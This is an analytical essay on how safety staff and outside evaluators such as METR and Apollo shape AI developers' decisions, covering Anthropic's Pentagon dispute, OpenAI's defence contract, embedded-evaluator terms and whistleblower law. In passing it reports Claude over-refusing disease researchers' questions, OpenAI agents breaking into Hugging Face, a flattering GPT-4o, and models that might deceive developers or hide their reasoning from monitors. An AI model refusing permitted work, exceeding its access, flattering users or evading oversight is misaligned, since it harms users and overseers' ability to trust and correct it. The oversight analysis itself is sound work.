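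Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did much of the negotiating himself. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, he exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, an under secretary. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026) describes Michael as a former dealmaker at Uber. On 24 February, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The court's account of the talks names no safety researcher, though it doesn't list everyone who attended the meeting.

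Safety research still informed the negotiations. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's training and testing gave it reason to think Claude was unsafe for both uses. In January he explained that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. It isn't clear who supplied that knowledge or whether they saw the drafts. Anthropic's current safety policy has its Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts, but it is also unclear whether the officer reviewed this one.

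In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two exceptions. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's models aren't reliable enough. More testing could in principle change that, and Anthropic had offered to work on it with the department, but the department hadn't accepted. His objection to mass surveillance was mostly about law and values. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A safety tester has a lot to contribute to the argument about weapons, but less to the one about surveillance.

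Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either exception. Once Claude runs on the department's classified systems, the company can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor on Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. The department and cloud providers test each new model before use, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it can influence its models only before the department puts them into operation.

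This arrangement gave Anthropic's safety staff almost no role after deployment, so the contract's wording was their last real chance to affect how the department used Claude. The exceptions may still have had some effect, because officials generally try to honor contracts. But Anthropic could have learned of a violation only from a leak or from the department itself.

One of Anthropic's offers also caused trouble later. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. He cited this as evidence that the company wanted a role in approving operations. Anthropic denied asking for such a role, and the judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that it had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic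 probably meant the exception as a concession. Someone used to thinking about how procedures fail might have pointed out that calling the company for permission would be impractical during a battle.

A safety researcher in the room probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. The two sides were arguing about who decides, and better evidence on Claude's reliability wouldn't have settled that. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. Amodei refused publicly the day before, and President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that bars suppliers from certain defence contracts. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement,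 and Anthropic received the formal designation later that day.

### Two courts on the same dispute

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two majority judges didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. They held that the statute before them doesn't require a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought it did.

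The appeals judges treated an ordinary product of safety research, teaching a model to refuse, as support for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. Anthropic had acknowledged that it trains restrictions into the model.

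According to Steptoe, the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This seems to be the 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also considered. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A safety analyst might have been useful at the contract stage, because anyone who had worked on the filters could have predicted that disease researchers would set them off.

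On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

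Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They warned that developers won't adopt safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. The government, meanwhile, worries that the limits will keep growing. At the hearing in May, its lawyer cited a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If the ruling stands, executives may be less keen to bring someone to negotiations whose job is to suggest new limits. They might also consult that person much earlier, so that they can raise every limit before the customer depends on the model.

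### OpenAI's agreement with the same department

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. The contract wording published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits "all lawful purposes", much the same phrase that Anthropic had refused to accept without its two exceptions. OpenAI argued that it had protected similar limits by other means. The models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controls and can update, and OpenAI may end the contract if the department breaks its terms.

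In its statement, OpenAI didn't name its negotiators or say whether safety staff reviewed the draft. It wrote that it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, so somebody there had assessed the safeguards before it signed. OpenAI didn't say who that was or whether they could have said no. In September, the Not For Private Gain campaign was still asking the company whether the board's safety committee had reviewed the contract.

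After the agreement is signed, OpenAI's engineers with security clearance help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". This gives OpenAI's researchers a considerably larger role than Anthropic's had. But OpenAI didn't publish the relevant clause, so "in the loop" could mean that a researcher reads the logs and can suspend the service, or only that researchers are copied on emails. Even a researcher with full access might be unable to describe a worrying result to the Safety Advisory Group unless its members also had clearance.

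OpenAI had to amend the agreement almost immediately. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could have allowed monitoring with some constraints. It was also unclear whether records bought from a data broker counted as private. Amodei had publicly described the problem of purchased records the day before OpenAI reached its deal. On 2 March, OpenAI announced new language that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, explicitly including the use of commercially acquired data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

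The amendment shows that the parties to a contract can reopen it within three days if both want to calm a public row. It may still leave a smaller gap, because the new language covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. According to the court papers, one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. OpenAI's monitoring software might detect this, but the published terms don't clearly forbid it.

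The clause on weapons has a similar weakness. It bars the department from letting the model direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control, and the department can change its policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. However, the wording it published gives a date only for the directive on testing such weapons, not for the laws and policies that require human control. The full contract may settle the point.

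OpenAI's stronger argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract excludes. A safety analyst could examine this technical claim by asking, for instance, whether a drone with a reliable data link could receive its targets from a model in the cloud.

In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety layer that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". After the memo leaked, Amodei (2026) apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* and said that the memo didn't reflect his considered views. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. This isn't evidence that they objected to OpenAI's contract, since OpenAI itself had told the government that it opposed the designation.

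It is hard to tell from the two contracts which company's safety staff were better placed. Anthropic insisted on firmer limits but had no way to check whether they were followed, while OpenAI accepted looser limits and kept some ability to monitor compliance. An analyst advising either company could reasonably have argued for the other's approach.

### Bargaining over METR's access to OpenAI

Developers also negotiate with outsiders who want to investigate them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. The terms mattered because METR could report only what it could see and had permission to publish.

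The scope of the work with METR caused friction inside OpenAI, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, told the newspaper he had raised concerns internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

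A safety researcher took part in the negotiations, and his managers gave him a role after he had disagreed with them. The public record doesn't show whether his argument got METR more access. The inquiry covered only 7–13 July, so it left out the three earlier warnings, but nothing published connects that limit to Glaese.

Her concern was legitimate. A leaked design would help OpenAI's competitors, and it could also help someone build a powerful model without safeguards, so secrecy has a safety argument too. Anthropic also withholds model architectures under its later agreement with METR. But Glaese was responsible for both sides of the trade-off. As with a disputed launch date, she could settle the matter herself, and the chief executive might then hear only a proposal for a limited inquiry. The known argument for wider access came from a researcher who presumably reported up to Glaese,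 which would make it uncomfortable to press the point.

A separate head of safety might have lost the argument anyway, and speed is important after an emergency. The inquiry also had some value despite its limits, since METR published its findings about six weeks after the breach and they were embarrassing enough to set off a national argument about AI safety. There is little evidence about who wanted what, and it comes mainly from OpenAI and Korbak. OpenAI dismissed Korbak in September, saying he had violated its policies on sensitive information, which he disputes.

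Korbak's experience illustrates the problem of secrecy. He discussed the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher METR had hired to help read the logs, on OpenAI's messaging system and on the private app Signal. OpenAI later said it hadn't approved the use of Signal. Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules on how staff may talk to outside investigators, which seems sensible whoever is right about the dismissal. Employees who work between two organisations need to know before the first conversation what they may tell the other side, and through which channel.

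### Specialists on arms-control delegations

Governments have long sent intelligence and verification specialists to arms-control talks. In the Interim Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. The agreement also barred both countries from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it didn't define "heavy". The American delegation asked for a definition. The Soviet side refused, so the Americans recorded their own in a unilateral statement. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the light missile it replaced.

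The delegation had found the problem before the signing but couldn't make the other side fix it. The episode doesn't show that specialists at the talks noticed the problem sooner than their colleagues in Washington, who could follow the same drafts.

A seat in the delegation also didn't guarantee a part in the real negotiation. Gerard Smith, who led the American team, complained in his memoir *Doubletalk* (1980) that Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, had bargained privately with the Soviet ambassador without telling the delegation. The understanding reached in those talks in May 1971 left unclear whether the freeze would cover missiles on submarines, and the two governments needed another year to settle the question.

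## What do outside evaluators working inside a company add?

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, but an outside body employs and pays them. Sherman Kent wanted something similar for intelligence analysts, although his analysts and the officials they advised worked for the same government.

### From an essay to six desks

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and called on every other frontier developer to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he saw evaluators as the way to verify that companies kept any promise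 to do so.

Dario Amodei conceded a weakness in the hundreds of pages that Anthropic already publishes about its models: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026) singled out that sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Sam Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

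Anthropic announced its agreement with the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The six work apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what they are doing.

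METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to redact information in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. CNA lists customer data, privileged information and certain architectural details among them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may then publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it took out. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted much more control over what outside reviewers could publish.

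An outside evaluator's right to comment on redactions is useful because readers may not otherwise know that anything was removed. If METR tells them that Anthropic removed an important figure without good reason, they can at least ask why.

Whether Anthropic should withhold model architecture is a harder question. The company fears leaks, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic nonetheless generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

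Some safety concerns are about a model's architecture. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in September told The Wall Street Journal that they had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable and harder to understand. Developers detect misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and some of the new designs might let a model reason for longer while writing less of it down. An evaluator who can't see the design might notice that the written reasoning had become shorter but not be able to find out why.

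### SecureBio and Accenture

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the third tier.

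SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and in October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. It makes sense for a company to try out an evaluator on a small job first, but an evaluator who hopes to move up a tier also has a reason to be agreeable, since Anthropic decides who moves up.

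Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's role is the least settled of the partners' roles. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. Anthropic promised its embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A month later, Anthropic described every partnership except METR's as early and more limited.

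Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two also do a great deal of other business together. In December 2025, Accenture announced that it would train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and give Anthropic's programming tool to tens of thousands of its developers. Amodei called this Anthropic's largest deployment ever.

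Anthropic wrote that money for embedded evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. For now, the arrangement seems to fail one of Anthropic's own four conditions for an evaluator, financial and operational independence from the company under evaluation. The other three are expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and take no payment that depends on their findings. Nothing suggests that Accenture's fee depends on its findings, but a consultant that embarrasses a major partner may also lose other business with that partner.

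### Shorter visits to OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a small version of the idea when Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

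OpenAI received a 61-page report from the pilot, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time. These terms were much more restrictive than the ones Anthropic had accepted a week before the summary came out, but they were probably easier to agree to for a three-week trial that began just after the Hugging Face attack.

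On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, is the main source for the terms of the agreements described below.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
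| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them. It also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers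 worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's staff apparently discussed the flattering version of GPT-4o on Slack in 2025, so an assessor with the same terms could have missed that warning.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to meet people who aren't on the approved list. But employees would also have to be willing to talk, and Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI denies dismissing the three for raising concerns.

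A four-month project with a list of approved contacts isn't employee-level access, so OpenAI hadn't yet kept Altman's promise. A bigger gap may be that, as thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. The projects could still reveal a lot, because METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, and Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may not remove a finding only because it is unfavourable.

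### What METR's reviews changed at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments for about a year before its staff began working inside the company. Its first published review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on the risk of a model sabotaging its developer's work. Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, including capability tests, an audit of the model's alignment, and trials with models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. METR also had its own earlier estimates of how long a task Claude models could complete. A reviewer who relies largely on the company's evidence can find flaws in its argument but is unlikely to discover an unfavorable result that the company left out.

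A much sharper disagreement followed in May 2026, when METR (2026) judged the evidence for a conclusion in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophe was very unlikely to result from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. It had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

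METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR asked for a larger survey with finer answer options, and for other measurements that would give earlier warning. It expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote an updated review to cover those changes. The review improved the written reasoning but couldn't have affected the launch, because customers already had the model.

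METR's October review of the August report's misalignment section seems to have followed the same pattern. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarised it as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. This could mean that Anthropic's judgments of risk are better than its arguments for them. It may also just be easy to agree that a model is safe when it can't do much harm, in which case the reviews will become a harder test as the models improve.

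In a larger investigation, published on 5 November, METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and its estimate depended on unreleased models that outsiders couldn't have tested.

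This is good evidence of what inside access adds, because someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress hadn't sped up much. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the findings and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her and METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk.

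Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. His argument has some merit, since METR's concern is that AI development will move too fast, but the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR on quite a lot. McCandlish stressed that this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so the heavy redactions don't show how Anthropic will apply the October terms.

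There is no public sign that any of these reviews changed a launch or a training run. McCandlish promised new safety and security measures and a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its safety policy, but it isn't clear whether METR's findings prompted either. A review might also change a decision without leaving a public trace, for example if an evaluator mentions a flaw to an engineer who fixes it that afternoon and neither thinks it worth publishing.

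### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside the largest banks. The idea is that a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place people there to catch dangerous ones early. Anthropic admits the parallel isn't perfect, and the differences are large. Examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, their agency can order the bank to change what it does, and the bank can't make them leave. But they generally have to keep their findings confidential. METR, by contrast, can tell the public what it found but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

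Some of the best evidence that examiners reduce risk comes from 1983, when the regulator of American savings and loans, which mostly lent for housing, moved one of its district offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of the supervisory staff didn't move, and the district's institutions had fewer examinations for some time afterwards. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche compared these institutions with similar ones elsewhere and found that the less supervised institutions took more risk and that more of them failed, at a high cost.

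This study is a better test than most of the bank studies on risk officers because the institutions hadn't chosen their level of supervision. The district included Texas, where oil and property prices swung sharply in the 1980s, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers allowed for that. More importantly for AI, the move took away people who could both examine an institution and make it change course. The study therefore can't show how much examination would achieve without the power to enforce, which METR lacks. It also measured the amount of supervision, not whether supervisors worked inside the institutions.

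Working inside a company can make evaluators too deferential to it. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff sought consensus and feared contradicting their bosses. Some interviewees thought supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and so had looked less hard for problems and pressed less hard for remedies. Beim later told ProPublica that one interviewee had seen this "capture" set in within three weeks, and that senior officials asked him to remove the quotation.

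Beim relied on interviews after a disaster, when people had every reason to look for someone to blame, so his report can't show how common deference was. But these supervisors had secure public salaries and legal backing. METR's staff have no legal backing and need Anthropic's cooperation every day, which should make them more vulnerable to the same pressure. Other researchers can criticise METR's published work for being too lenient, a protection the supervisors lacked. Rotating people through the posts might also help, though newcomers need time to learn the company's systems.

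### Objections and replies

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs remarked in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with what a large company writes. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack supports him. Three researchers had six days on site in total and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounted. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.)

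A small team doesn't have to read everything, though, if it can choose what to look at. Suppose one in ten training environments is faulty, close to the share that Anthropic flagged in its April review. Evaluators who picked 50 at random would have a 99.5 per cent chance of drawing at least one that was faulty (1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995). If only one in 1,000 was faulty, their chance would be about 5 per cent. So six people could probably detect sloppy habits across the company, but they would easily miss a single disastrous training run unless someone told them where to look. Random checks also work only if the company doesn't choose the sample, so OpenAI's list of approved contacts is a handicap.

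A company can also withdraw access that it granted voluntarily. An evaluator who wants to return next year may soften this year's report. Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic, especially after promising the access so publicly, but a company could let an agreement lapse or answer questions more slowly. A legal requirement would make access more secure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in legislation. OpenAI linked its programme to the White House accord of September, which isn't legally binding.

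David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says in response that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million over six months. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR does accept free access to models and free tokens (the units in which companies charge for using a model), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. These ties are much weaker than Accenture's, but it would still be better if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

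None of these evaluators can stop a launch. One argument for keeping it that way is that an evaluator with a veto would share the blame for every model it let through, and engineers might tell it less. But the May review shows the drawback of an assessment that appears after release. A company could avoid much of this problem by giving the evaluators' report, with its disagreements intact, to the people who decide on a release before they make the decision. As a possible first step, OpenAI plans to have Transluce return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it is due to receive information on how alignment test results inform release decisions.

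## What can safety staff do when their reporting line fails?

Safety analysts whose manager drops or softens a finding can put an objection in writing, go over the manager's head, use an anonymous channel or contact a regulator. They can also talk to an outside researcher or a journalist, or resign. The later steps are generally harder on the analyst, and California law protects only some of them.

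### Written dissent and going over a manager's head

In the invented example, the note on the logging problem ended up as "seen in an early version, fixed". The tester's easiest option is to add a dated objection that 50 clean runs don't show that the fix worked, and ask for it to go to the launch meeting with the summary. Perhaps nobody at the meeting would read it, but an auditor could later see who knew what. At Anthropic, internal criticism of a Risk Report already goes up with the report, but a tester who objects in writing still loses some goodwill with the person who writes their annual review.

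If a manager won't pass on a tester's concern, the tester can try a more senior executive or a director. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected violations without going through the Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers employees who suspect a violation to the company's Raising Concerns Policy. These routes are more useful to someone who can point to a broken rule than to someone who thinks the company followed its rules and still made a bad decision.

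Escalating a concern also helps only if senior leaders haven't heard it or might change their minds. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes this account, which comes from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October, citing The New York Times. If the account is accurate, the two employees got past any obstacle in their reporting line but failed to persuade the executives.

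Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had also taken security concerns to executives and the board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). Staff warned, for example, that too many employees could read internal technical documents and that the company checked some software tools too loosely. The warnings began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, and some staff thought that management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. In August 2026, years after the first warnings, it moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one source. The five sources may not know everything the board did in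 between.

Taking concerns to the board can be personally risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, says OpenAI fired him on a pretext because he had taken security concerns to the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi finds this claim credible. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* instead reported in 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information.

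### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, gives some safety staff a legal right to report. It protects any "covered employee", which it defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring also counts, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

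Someone who tests whether models can help with biological weapons clearly qualifies for whistleblower protection, but an engineer on the training team who happens to notice something odd may not. Contractors don't qualify because legislators removed them from the provisions, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. METR's six researchers at Anthropic presumably don't qualify either, since METR employs them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

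The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A tester who worried in April 2025 that ChatGPT was flattering vulnerable users would have had no claim on this ground, however badly individuals were harmed.

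The other ground is that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. A large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A tester will often find this ground easier to use, because showing that the company skipped a promised test takes less evidence than showing that a model could kill 50 people. This ground gives staff less protection when the framework is vague, because a company that promised only to "consider" a test can skip it without violating the framework.

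Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, to anyone with authority over them, or to another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting, or use a policy or contract to prevent them from doing so. It must also tell them about these rights, for instance in a yearly written notice.

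Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives the revenue threshold as $500 million a year, although the ban on retaliation also applies to smaller frontier developers. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

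That timetable is too slow for a launch. If the tester in the invented example reports the logging problem three weeks beforehand, the first update may arrive a week after customers get the model, and the directors may not hear about the report for three months. The channel may not keep the tester anonymous either. If only two people ran the 200 tests, management can guess which of them complained.

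An employee who doesn't expect the company to act can report to the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. A report might help the state build a case like the one it has brought against OpenAI, but it probably wouldn't stop a launch, because SB 53's penalties apply after a violation.

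The law gives more protection to employees who can show that they were punished for reporting. They must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The company can still discipline someone for unrelated conduct. An employee who mishandles a document while raising a concern gives the company a possible defence, so it is safer to handle files carefully even when the concern is urgent.

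### What an employee still can't safely disclose

SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, the public or outside researchers. Confidentiality agreements still apply to those disclosures, so an employee who tells a reporter about a new model's architecture may be fired and sued, even if the architecture is what makes the model dangerous. The employee could describe the same design to the attorney general, whose office may not have anyone able to judge it.

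The law also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. An analyst worried about the defence department's use of a model therefore has a weaker legal position than one worried about a commercial product, and may also be unable to discuss classified details with colleagues.

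SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, so employees outside the covered group can still use that law to report violations of SB 53's transparency rules. It is much less help to a product engineer who sees a danger but no violation of the law.

### Talking to outside researchers

An outside researcher may understand a technical worry better than a regulator's lawyers and can sometimes publish it. Contact is safest for staff when the company has approved it, but approval removes most of the privacy. Apollo Research's formal conversations with approved OpenAI staff go on the record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Those employees know they are allowed to take part, but they can hardly use such a meeting to complain about their boss in confidence.

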